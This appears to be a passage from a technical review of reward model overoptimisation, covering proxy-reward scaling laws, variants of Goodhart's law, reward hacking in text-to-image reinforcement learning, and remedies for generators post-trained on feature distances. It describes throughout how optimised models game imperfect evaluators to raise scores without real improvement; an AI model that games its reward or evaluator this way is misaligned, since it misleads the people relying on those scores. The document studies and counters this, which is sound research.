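"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares two methods of optimising against a proxy reward model. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For both methods, the distance $d$ between the outputs and those of the starting model is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4.

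In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, following these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then found that it held up to $n=60{,}000$.

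Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ under best-of-$n$ sampling, so the gold score is $d(1-0.1d)$. Its slope, $1-0.2d$, is zero at $d=5$.

| Distance from the starting model, $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The gain peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$ and is gone at $d=10$, after which the answers are worse than the starting model's. (These coefficients were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Reaching $d=5$ by best-of-$n$ sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.) The gain disappears at twice the distance of the peak under the first formula, and at $e$ times that distance (about 2.7) under the second.

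The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so it could not reveal the decline. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A penalty on KL divergence, which researchers often add to keep a model close to its starting point, didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

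How much more data helps is the subject of a recent follow-up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, then 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The formula fitted the peaks very well, but for the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well.

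Both experiments measure how well a small model imitates a large one. Neither involves new human votes, and Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that people's choices can differ from what they want, another source of error that their setup leaves out.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The reason the gold score falls, rather than just levelling off, depends on the kind of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

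Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, so that choosing a high score partly means choosing a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with artificial agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. If the proxy is the goal $G$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed around zero, the expected goal at a proxy score of $p$ is

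$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid p]=p\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of any gain in the score is real. The earlier example of teams that keep the best of 20 generators by FID used the same formula. In this formula, the goal always rises with the proxy, only more slowly, so it can't explain a fall in the goal.

When an evaluator occasionally makes huge errors, selecting more strongly for a high score can make the results worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A simpler example shows a similar effect. Suppose image quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one image in a thousand has a flaw that adds 10 to its score. Picking the highest-scoring of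 10 images gives an average quality of 1.5, and picking from 100 gives 2.3. Picking from 1,000 gives only 1.4, because a group that large usually contains a flawed image, which gets the highest score because of the extra 10 points.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the outputs outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length when answers are far too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect this to be the main reason for the fall in their gold scores. For feature distances, the clearest examples are the noise images whose features match those of photographs. Inception learned from photographs, and its features carry little information about how an image looks when the image is nothing like a photograph.

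In causal Goodhart, the optimised feature accompanies quality but does not produce it. A generator that draws better faces probably also reproduces the seat belts and bow ties around them more accurately, because better training improves both. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues adjusted the mix of such objects directly, and FID fell without any visible improvement in the faces.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the adversarial variant as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. This describes the researchers who optimised noise or selected images to lower FID. A generator in ordinary training is not an adversary because it has no intent, though gradient descent may lead it to produce some of the same images.

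Deliberate attacks on feature distances thus provide examples of all four variants, but ordinary training mostly resembles the regressional one. For example, when pMF-B was trained on Inception features, both its Inception and CLIP scores improved, but the Inception score improved far more, so the proxy overstated the gain. The regressional variant alone does not explain an actual decline. The best candidate for a decline is the JiT-B run in which the CLIP distance rose while the Inception distance fell.

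### Image generators trained on rewards

Reward models for images have some of the same weaknesses as the encoders used to compute feature distances, partly because many are built from those encoders. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, are CLIP models fine-tuned on human preferences.

In an early study, *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared reward models with people's judgements. They generated 27,500 images from 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. They then calculated how often each reward model scored a matching image higher than a non-matching one for the same prompt, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. On prompts that specified a number of objects, such as "three deer", PickScore was right 73% of the time, ImageReward 66%, CLIP 60%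 and BLIP-2 57%.

When Kim and colleagues trained the generator on these rewards for too long, its pictures matched their prompts less well and looked worse. They printed examples as evidence but didn't plot human ratings against the amount of training. Even without this training, the images that BLIP-2 ranked highest looked worse as the number of finished pictures it chose from grew from 16 to 256.

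Kim and colleagues used human judges to test a corrected reward, which compares an image's score for its own prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts. The judges found that images generated after reinforcement learning on this reward matched their prompts far better but were of lower quality. The researchers suspect that the reward caused the drop in quality, because they had tuned it on judgements mainly about how well images matched their prompts.

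A similar trade-off appears in newer generators. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the text-to-image model Janus-Pro on HPS, a reward that estimates human preference. They also combined HPS with Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to rate the results.

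| Generator | Reward in training | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro-1B | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

Training on HPS improved the smaller generator on all three ratings. The larger one's pictures became more attractive but 13% less realistic, and matched their prompts slightly less well. It started from much higher ratings, so a plausible explanation is that it had fewer faults that HPS can help correct. Adding the object detector improved all three ratings, but Hong and colleagues still found unnaturally strong colours and distorted objects in the pictures after the combined training.

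One test of why these defects survive used 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as free of artefacts and the other as flawed. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in only 53% of the pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample this small. The Aesthetic Score, a small network that rates CLIP features, did so in 42%, and ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards, in 68%. If a reward doesn't reliably score clean images above flawed ones, training on it won't keep a generator from producing flaws.

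One experiment tested this explanation by adding a reward for the absence of artefacts. The larger generator's realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661, well above its starting value, while its aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582. HPS had apparently been rewarding some of the exaggerated colour that made the pictures less realistic.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as the reward rising while people judge the images to be worse. By that definition, the GPT-4o ratings are strong hints of reward hacking but not proof, because they come from another learned evaluator rather than people.

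Better reward models have not eliminated the problem. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image optimised for HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, that scores highly and looks appealing but violates details of its prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of votes covering more than 100 generators. The researchers randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added noise, to make the score depend less on such properties. They still added a separate penalty for the reward hacking they observed.

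### The loss of variety

A reward model scores one image at a time, and a generator's reward is the average score of its images. The generator can therefore raise its reward by making only the kind of picture that scores best.

Suppose two pictures of dogs have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7. A generator that makes each half the time averages 0.8, and one that makes only the first averages 0.9, so training on the reward favours repetition. Training on the Fréchet distance removes that repetition. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for the first picture and $-1$ for the second, and real photographs have each value equally often. The varied generator matches their mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, so its Fréchet distance is zero. The repetitive one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so its distance is $1^2+1^2=2$.

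Several recent papers have observed this loss of variety in generators trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each image's reward with those of other images made for the same prompt. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) plots the outputs using DreamSim, a learned measure of image similarity, and reports that the area they cover shrinks steadily throughout training. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the loss to reward models' preference for particular styles, compositions and colours. According to *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work often overlooked the problem because it did not measure how varied the finished generator's images were.

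A penalty on KL divergence limits the collapse. If the penalty has strength $\tau$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each image by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the image's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. With the two dogs and $\tau=0.1$, the better-scoring picture would make up 88% of the output. With $\tau=1$, it would make up 55%, so a stronger penalty preserves more variety but gains less reward.

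A similar constraint on entropy, a measure of randomness, can fail to keep images varied. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) examines generators that add noise at each step. The noise schedule fixes their entropy, so it stays constant even while the finished images become more alike.

Fréchet training can instead make pictures more varied, as it did when pMF-B was trained on Inception features. But it protects only the variety that affects the features' mean and covariance, and a feature loss that compares each output with its own reference does not protect even that.

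### How far the comparison holds

Reward models and frozen encoders are both fixed, incomplete evaluators, and a generator can learn to score well on either one without improving in the ways people care about. In *AdvFD*, Gao and colleagues treat Fréchet hacking as one case of a wider problem that includes reward over-optimisation.

A distance cannot fall below zero, and real photographs score close to zero, whereas a reward can rise above that of any photograph. If a reward model gives higher scores to vivid colours, for instance, it may keep raising the score for saturation beyond that of any photograph. A distance that registers colour would penalise pictures for being either more or less saturated than photographs. The Inception Score is like a reward in this respect, which is why the stress test could push it far above the score of real photographs.

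The floor limits how good the score can get, but it doesn't prevent bad pictures, since noise images can also score well. A floor also normally helps by making the gradient fade as the distance approaches zero. FD-loss weakens this benefit because Yang and colleagues rescale the loss to keep the gradient strong until the distance is very small.

A KL penalty keeps the generator close to its starting model, including that model's faults, whereas a Fréchet distance pulls it towards real photographs. This may be one reason post-training on a distance has improved pictures so often, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

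Feature distances may be easier to exploit than rewards in one respect. Most of the reward experiments described here used reinforcement learning, in which the generator learns only from the scores of finished images. Fréchet training passes the encoder's gradient back to the pixels, which shows which faint patterns would lower the distance. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that training on a reward's gradient makes reward hacking more likely for this reason. This is still a hypothesis, and the improvements from Fréchet training show that access to the gradient isn't always harmful.

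The gold model has no true equivalent in the Fréchet experiments. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's setup, the gold score is correct by definition because every proxy was trained on its labels. A held-out encoder such as CLIP is just another imperfect measure, so its disagreement with the training measure in the JiT-B run doesn't establish that the images had started to get worse.

Retraining the reward model on human labels for fresh answers might also have a counterpart for learned distances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for reinforcement learning predicts that retraining $k$ times along the way adds a gain of $\beta d\log k$, provided that the coefficients stay the same in every round. The closest equivalent for a distance is an encoder that keeps changing during training, though it learns to separate generated images from real ones without new human labels.

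### A curve that nobody has measured

None of these experiments has shown human judgement of a generator rising and then falling while the generator trained on a feature distance. Yang and colleagues had voters compare generators only before and after training, and Ding and colleagues showed participants only the outputs of finished networks. Nierula and colleagues collected judgements from many stages of training, but their generator had not trained on FID.

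The full curves for reward models come from gold models, which stand in for human judges. The studies of image generators rely on printed examples, ratings by GPT-4o or human judgements at a few points. It is therefore reasonable to expect quality as judged by people to rise and then fall with both kinds of evaluator, but this has not yet been measured for feature distances.

KL divergence from the starting model would be hard to calculate for the horizontal axis, because a one-step generator produces images without giving their probabilities. Researchers could instead plot human preference against training steps or the distance, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

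The number of votes needed is a more serious obstacle. Suppose people compare pictures from each stage of training with the original generator's, and the newer pictures receive 60% of the votes at one stage but 55% at a later one. Detecting that drop reliably would take roughly 1,600 independent votes per stage, or about 16,000 for ten stages. That is more than five times as many as Yang and colleagues collected for their whole study.

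## Experiments with remedies

If a generator produces flawed images because its training encoder misses some defects, adding an encoder that detects them should help. Researchers have tried this with frozen encoders and with one that continues to be trained. Others kept the same encoders and changed how the loss compares their features. These experiments also test the proposed explanations, because if a remedy works without changing the supposed cause, the real cause is probably something else.

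### Several frozen encoders at once

FD-loss extends easily to several encoders by summing their distances. Yang and colleagues already divide each distance by its current value, so an encoder with large raw distances can't dominate the sum. Each row below shows pMF-B after 50 epochs, and none of these runs used ConvNeXt, DINOv2 or CLIP for training.

| Trained on | FID | FDr6 | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | CLIP | FDr3 |
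|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not post-trained | 3.31 | 13.70 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 11.8 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.0 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.9 |
| SigLIP and Inception | 0.89 | 5.95 | 0.95 | 4.99 | 13.75 | 6.6 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 5.1 |

Training on three encoders cut the held-out CLIP ratio by 58%, compared with 10% for training on Inception alone, and kept nearly all of the FID gain. This fits the diagnosis, since a generator trained on three encoders has fewer ways to score well with bad pictures.

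The number of encoders explains only part of the gain. Training with SigLIP alone brought CLIP's ratio down to 10.84, and adding Inception raised it to 13.75. The encoders compete for the same training steps, and SigLIP's own ratio ended at 3.61 when it was the only training encoder and at 6.94 when it was one of three. Much of the improvement over Inception therefore came from including SigLIP. The three together beat SigLIP alone by a smaller margin, with an FDr3 of 5.1 against 5.9 on pMF-B and 5.2 against 7.1 on JiT-L.

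The gap between training and held-out encoders also persists in the larger pMF-H. After 100 epochs of training on all three encoders, its ratio was 0.35 on MAE, far below that of real photographs, but remained 5.77 on CLIP, which was held out. Voters preferred this generator to the original, so the gap doesn't prove that the training made the pictures worse. Yang and colleagues still believe that generated pictures have some flaws that none of the encoders they tried can detect.

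### An encoder that keeps learning

Any fixed set of encoders has the same gaps at the end of training as at the beginning. Gao and colleagues therefore add a fourth encoder that changes during training. They call the method adversarial Fréchet distance, or AdvFD, and it alternates between two kinds of update:

1. All the encoders stay fixed. The generator changes to reduce the Fréchet distances under the three frozen encoders, plus a smaller contribution from the fourth.
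2. The generator stays fixed. The fourth encoder changes to increase the distance between the features of real and generated pictures. This happens after every second generator update, with a limit on the size of the gradient.

The fourth encoder starts as a copy of Inception. It joins the loss after 1,000 steps and reaches its full weight over the next 4,000. The contest resembles the one in a GAN, but a GAN's discriminator usually gives each picture a single score, whereas this encoder produces a list of features for the Fréchet formula.

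An encoder rewarded for a large distance can increase it by multiplying all its features by ten, without getting better at telling real pictures from generated ones. Suppose pictures have two independent properties, $a$ and $b$, each with a standard deviation of 1. The generated pictures match real ones on $a$, but their average on $b$ is too low by 1. The encoder outputs one feature, initially $a+0.1b$, so the flaw lowers the feature's average by only 0.1.

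| Feature | Distance | Distance after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| $a+0.1b$, the starting feature | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $a+b$, with more weight on the flaw | 1 | 0.5 |
| $10a+b$, the starting feature times ten | 1 | 0.01 |

Both changes raise the plain distance a hundredfold, but only the change to $a+b$ directs the generator's attention to the flaw. Whitening removes the reward for the other one. It subtracts the mean of the real features and rescales them so that their covariance becomes the identity matrix:

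$$\bar\psi(x)=\big(\psi(x)-\mu_r\big)\,(\Sigma_r+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by nearly zero where the real features hardly vary.

Gao and colleagues compared AdvFD with two other additions to FD-loss on JiT-B, PatchGAN and DMD. PatchGAN is a discriminator that scores small patches of an image. DMD (distribution matching distillation) guides the generator using a diffusion model and a second network that continues to train.

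| JiT-B trained with | FID | FDr6 | FDr3 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss on three frozen encoders | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss and PatchGAN | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 |
| FD-loss and DMD | 1.77 | 5.90 | 6.75 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| AdvFD, whitening only the frozen encoders | 13.49 | 28.32 | 21.66 |

Whitening is essential. Without it, the fourth encoder's features grew several orders of magnitude larger than those of a frozen copy, and the generated images became incoherent.

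PatchGAN made the held-out score 5% worse, so having a network learn alongside the generator isn't enough by itself to improve that score. DMD's held-out gain was 70% of AdvFD's, though Gao and colleagues describe it as limited. DMD looks poor mainly on FID, the score most open to doubt.

The benefit of AdvFD depends heavily on the generator. Compared with FD-loss, it lowered FDr3 by 29% on JiT-B, 41% on JiT-L and 34% on JiT-H, but by only 6% on pMF-L and 7% on pMF-H. The JiT generators had to learn to generate images in one step during post-training, while the pMF generators could already do so.

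Starting the fourth encoder from SigLIP or MAE gave an FDr3 of about 7.4, compared with 6.03 for Inception. Gao and colleagues suggest that SigLIP and MAE are less sensitive to fine texture because they cut pictures into patches. But to save memory they trained only a small add-on to those two encoders, while they trained all of Inception, and this may explain the difference just as well. An Inception with random starting weights reached 7.63. All four versions beat FD-loss on the held-out encoders.

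### Whether freezing is the cause

Gao and colleagues consider Inception the easiest encoder to exploit, yet it was their best choice for the fourth encoder. They conclude that the trouble with Inception comes from keeping it frozen. To test this, they trained JiT-B again with the same extra Inception encoder, but without updating it.

| Extra Inception | FID | FDr6 | FDr3 | Average FDr of the three original training encoders |
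|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 | 2.6 |
| Frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 | 13.3 |
| Trainable | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 | 1.8 |

The trainable version is clearly better, but the frozen one's failure doesn't fit the diagnosis. If the generator had been exploiting the frozen encoders, its training distances would have fallen while the held-out ones stalled or rose. Instead, the training distances rose fivefold, and the held-out score got only 3% worse. Even FID got worse, although Inception now appeared in the loss twice. Something went wrong with the optimisation, perhaps because the whitened distance conflicted with the ordinary ones. The test is therefore little evidence of how an extra frozen encoder would have affected the results if the optimisation had worked.

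Better evidence comes from a method that leaves every encoder frozen. Liu and colleagues post-train generators with a loss called the Amortised Fréchet Distance (AMFD), applied to the features of SigLIP, Inception and MAE. AMFD uses the moment-estimating network described earlier to predict the mean and covariance of these features, for both real pictures and the generator's current ones, whereas FD-loss calculates them. Training alternates between improving these predictions and moving the generator's features towards the real statistics. For instance, if the predicted mean of a feature is 4 for real pictures and 6 for generated ones, the loss pushes that feature down in every new picture, in proportion to the difference of 2. A similar term corrects the covariance.

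Nothing in AMFD searches for new defects. Yet its FDr6 scores almost coincide with those of AdvFD:

| Generator | FD-loss | AdvFD | AMFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 5.53 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| JiT-L | 3.24 | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| JiT-H | 2.65 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| pMF-B | 3.50 | 3.32 | 3.43 |
| pMF-L | 2.09 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| pMF-H | 1.89 | 1.74 | 1.75 |

Half of FDr6 comes from the training encoders, but the held-out scores also agree where both are available. On JiT-L, the average over the three held-out encoders fell from 5.46 with FD-loss to 3.1 with AMFD and 3.20 with AdvFD.

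So frozen encoders can't be the main reason why FD-loss did so much worse on JiT. A likelier reason is that FD-loss is hard to optimise when the generator starts far from being able to produce images in one step. Liu and colleagues found that FD-loss diverged completely when they started from JiT models early in their ordinary training, while AMFD still converged. The extended JiT-B run also fits this explanation, because the distances being minimised rose during training. Gaps in the frozen encoders may still account for the error that neither method removed, since an FDr3 of about 3 is well above the photographs' score of 1.

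AMFD usually had a slightly worse FID than FD-loss, for example 0.85 against 0.77 on pMF-H. Whether this is a drawback depends on how informative FID still is below 1.

### Pictures that have to match a prompt

FD-loss pools the features of all pictures, whatever their labels or prompts. AMFD can also predict separate statistics for each prompt, so a picture of a cat made for the prompt "dog" would raise the loss.

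Liu and colleagues tested both versions on three text-to-image generators. PixelGen and the base version of FLUX.2 [klein] normally run their networks 100 times per picture, and a faster FLUX.2 [klein] needs four runs. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. PickScore is the learned model of human preference mentioned earlier, and higher scores are better on both measures.

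| Version | PixelGen, GenEval | PixelGen, PickScore | FLUX.2 base, GenEval | FLUX.2 base, PickScore | Four-step FLUX.2, GenEval | Four-step FLUX.2, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.794 | 21.02 | 0.778 | 21.50 | 0.794 | 21.85 |
| One step, FD-loss | 0.650 | 20.33 | 0.743 | 21.31 | 0.802 | 21.62 |
| One step, AMFD without prompts | 0.713 | 20.68 | 0.749 | 21.37 | 0.813 | 21.77 |
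| One step, AMFD with prompts | 0.760 | 20.80 | 0.833 | 21.41 | 0.846 | 21.85 |

With FD-loss, the one-step versions of both many-step generators scored lower than the originals on GenEval and PickScore. Only the four-step FLUX.2 improved on GenEval, but its PickScore fell.

Adding the prompts to the loss made the largest difference on the FLUX.2 base model, where the GenEval score rose from 0.749 to 0.833. A better image encoder alone could not have produced this gain, because a loss that doesn't include the prompt can't penalise a good image that fails to match it. Training on a feature-space distance can therefore give poor results because the loss omits relevant information, even if the encoder captures everything in the image.

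On ImageNet, using the class labels made the results slightly worse (an FDr6 of 1.93 instead of 1.75 for pMF-H). Each class has few photographs to learn from, and in a test on real Inception features the error in the predicted means was about 540 times as large with labels as without them.

### Ten encoders and every moment

The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, and adding encoders doesn't change that. Feng and colleagues addressed both limits in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*. They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that gives two features a similarity of 1 if they are identical and nearly 0 if they are far apart:

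$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(r,r')+\mathbb{E}\,k(g,g')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r,g),\qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are features of two real pictures, and $g$ and $g'$ are features of two generated ones. Lowering the middle term spreads generated pictures apart, and the last term draws them towards real ones. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions of features are identical. In the earlier example of a normally distributed feature compared with one that is always $+1$ or $-1$, the Fréchet distance was zero, but the squared MMD with $\sigma=1$ is about 0.044.

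The method, called iRDM, trains on ten encoders. For each encoder, it condenses the features of all 1.28 million training photographs into 4,096 representative points, which it compares with 5,120 newly generated pictures at each step. It drops an encoder from the loss once the generated pictures score as well on it as real validation photographs do. It divides the weight among the remaining encoders, giving the most to the one on which the generated pictures score worst.

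Feng and colleagues first tested this more thorough comparison with a single encoder, DINOv2. They scored the generator by sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features onto random lines, sorts the values from each set and compares them in order. As with FDr, real validation photographs score 1. After 1,000 steps, the generator's score under DINOv2 had fallen from 1.81 to 1.01. Its images of lizards had become hard to tell from photographs, but its typewriters still had implausible keys.

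This result suggests that comparing every moment doesn't fix the problems of using a single encoder. But the evidence comes from only two printed classes, and the typewriters stayed about the same rather than getting worse. An overall score for 1,000 classes can also be excellent while a few classes remain poor.

Feng and colleagues then applied the full method to the pMF-H model that Yang and colleagues had trained on three encoders. They scored the resulting model with 14 encoders, four of which had not been used in the iRDM training.

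| Encoders | Score before | Score after iRDM | Share of the excess over 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten used in training | 2.08 | 1.21 | 81% |
| Four held out | 1.98 | 1.54 | 45% |

The improvement on the four held-out encoders was only about half as large as on the training encoders. One of the four, the encoder half of the FLUX image autoencoder, showed no gain (1.35 before and 1.36 after). The training score therefore still overstates progress with ten encoders, though much less than with Inception alone.

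Researchers disagree about how much the extra moments contribute. In a test of 100 steps on DINOv2 alone, three versions of MMD all finished closer to real photographs than the Fréchet distance did. But in Liu and colleagues' comparison on the four-step FLUX.2, AMFD scored 0.846 on GenEval by matching two moments of three encoders, while iRDM scored 0.826. With ten encoders, AMFD scored 0.845. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that two moments provide enough guidance. However, the two methods also differ in how they estimate the statistics and use the prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra moments.

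iRDM's text-to-image scores should also be read with some caution. Feng and colleagues chose its reference pictures partly by PickScore and partly by whether an object detector confirmed that they met GenEval's requirements. A generator that imitates such pictures should do well on both tests. In their own evaluation, the one-step model beat the four-step original on PickScore, 22.76 to 22.58, but in Liu and colleagues' evaluation it scored slightly lower, 21.82 to 21.85.

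### Stopping early and other simple measures

The easiest remedy would be to stop training when the distance measured by a held-out encoder starts to rise. None of these groups tested this rule. In the JiT-B run trained on Inception, it would have stopped training around step 50,000, before CLIP's distance grew by 8.5%. It is unknown whether the pictures looked better then than at the end.

Choosing which encoder to monitor is difficult. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on SigLIP, ConvNeXt's ratio rose while CLIP's fell. A stopping rule based on ConvNeXt could have ended a run that looked successful to the researchers and by CLIP's ratio. If an encoder is used to decide when to stop training, its final score is also no longer independent, so a fair test needs another encoder that was not used for training or stopping.

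The iRDM rule that drops an encoder once its target is met is a kind of early stopping, but it decides when to stop using the same encoders that train the generator. After 100 steps, the worst encoder's score was 3.49 with the rule and 4.06 with equal weights, while the average was nearly the same (1.88 against 1.90). Feng and colleagues do not claim that the pictures looked better. Such a rule prevents a generator from overshooting on an encoder, but it would also have stopped the DINOv2 run while the typewriters were still wrong.

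Only indirect evidence supports using smaller learning rates. The stress test that ruined pMF-B used a hundred times the normal rate, but it also trained on the Inception Score. Feng and colleagues saw a related effect with drifting, a loss that pulls generated features towards real ones within each batch. At its original rate of 0.0004, intended for training from scratch, drifting made the finished generator worse. At 0.000001 it improved the generator, though less than any of the other losses they tried. It would be useful to train JiT-B on Inception at several rates and compare CLIP's score at equal Inception scores, since a slower run might reach the same point later.

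Researchers often keep a pixel or denoising loss alongside the feature loss when each output has a reference. This stabilised the reconstruction of photographs from AlexNet features but barely reduced SwinIR's checkerboards. The main Fréchet post-training runs described here drop the denoising loss. DMD comes closest to restoring it, and its lower FDr3 on JiT-B is mildly encouraging. A plain denoising loss would blur a one-step generator's pictures towards the average photograph. Applying it only to lightly noised photographs would avoid that blur, but the loss would then constrain the one-step pictures only through the parameters that both tasks share.

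### Encoders judging encoders

The evidence for these remedies comes almost entirely from scores computed by other networks. Yang and colleagues asked people to vote, but the voters never saw images from a generator trained on Inception alone, so the votes are little help in judging the value of extra encoders. Gao and colleagues support AdvFD with encoder scores and sample images printed in the paper. Liu and colleagues support AMFD with the same kinds of evidence, plus GenEval and PickScore. Feng and colleagues offer PickScore as a substitute for human judgement.

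PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP model and has encoder weaknesses of its own. It scored iRDM's picture above the starting generator's in 71.2% of pairs made from the same noise. It also scored iRDM's pictures above real photographs 63.6% of the time, even though iRDM's pictures are still further from the training set than real photographs are by Feng and colleagues' own distance. PickScore predicts which picture people would choose for a prompt, so an attractive picture can score higher than an ordinary snapshot without looking more real.

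Held-out encoders give stronger evidence, but DINOv2 and CLIP have much in common with the training encoders SigLIP and MAE. If all of them miss the same defect, a remedy could improve every score without fixing it. The tests also cover a narrow range of pictures. AdvFD's results are limited to ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, and *ViRDM* (2026), which adapts representation distribution matching to video, notes that AMFD, AdvFD and RDM had not been studied on video.

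People could compare FD-loss and AdvFD directly by judging pairs of pictures, since both methods can start from the same JiT-B and use the same noise. If 60% of people preferred AdvFD's picture, about 200 independent votes would usually be enough to detect the preference, roughly 7% of the number Yang and colleagues collected.
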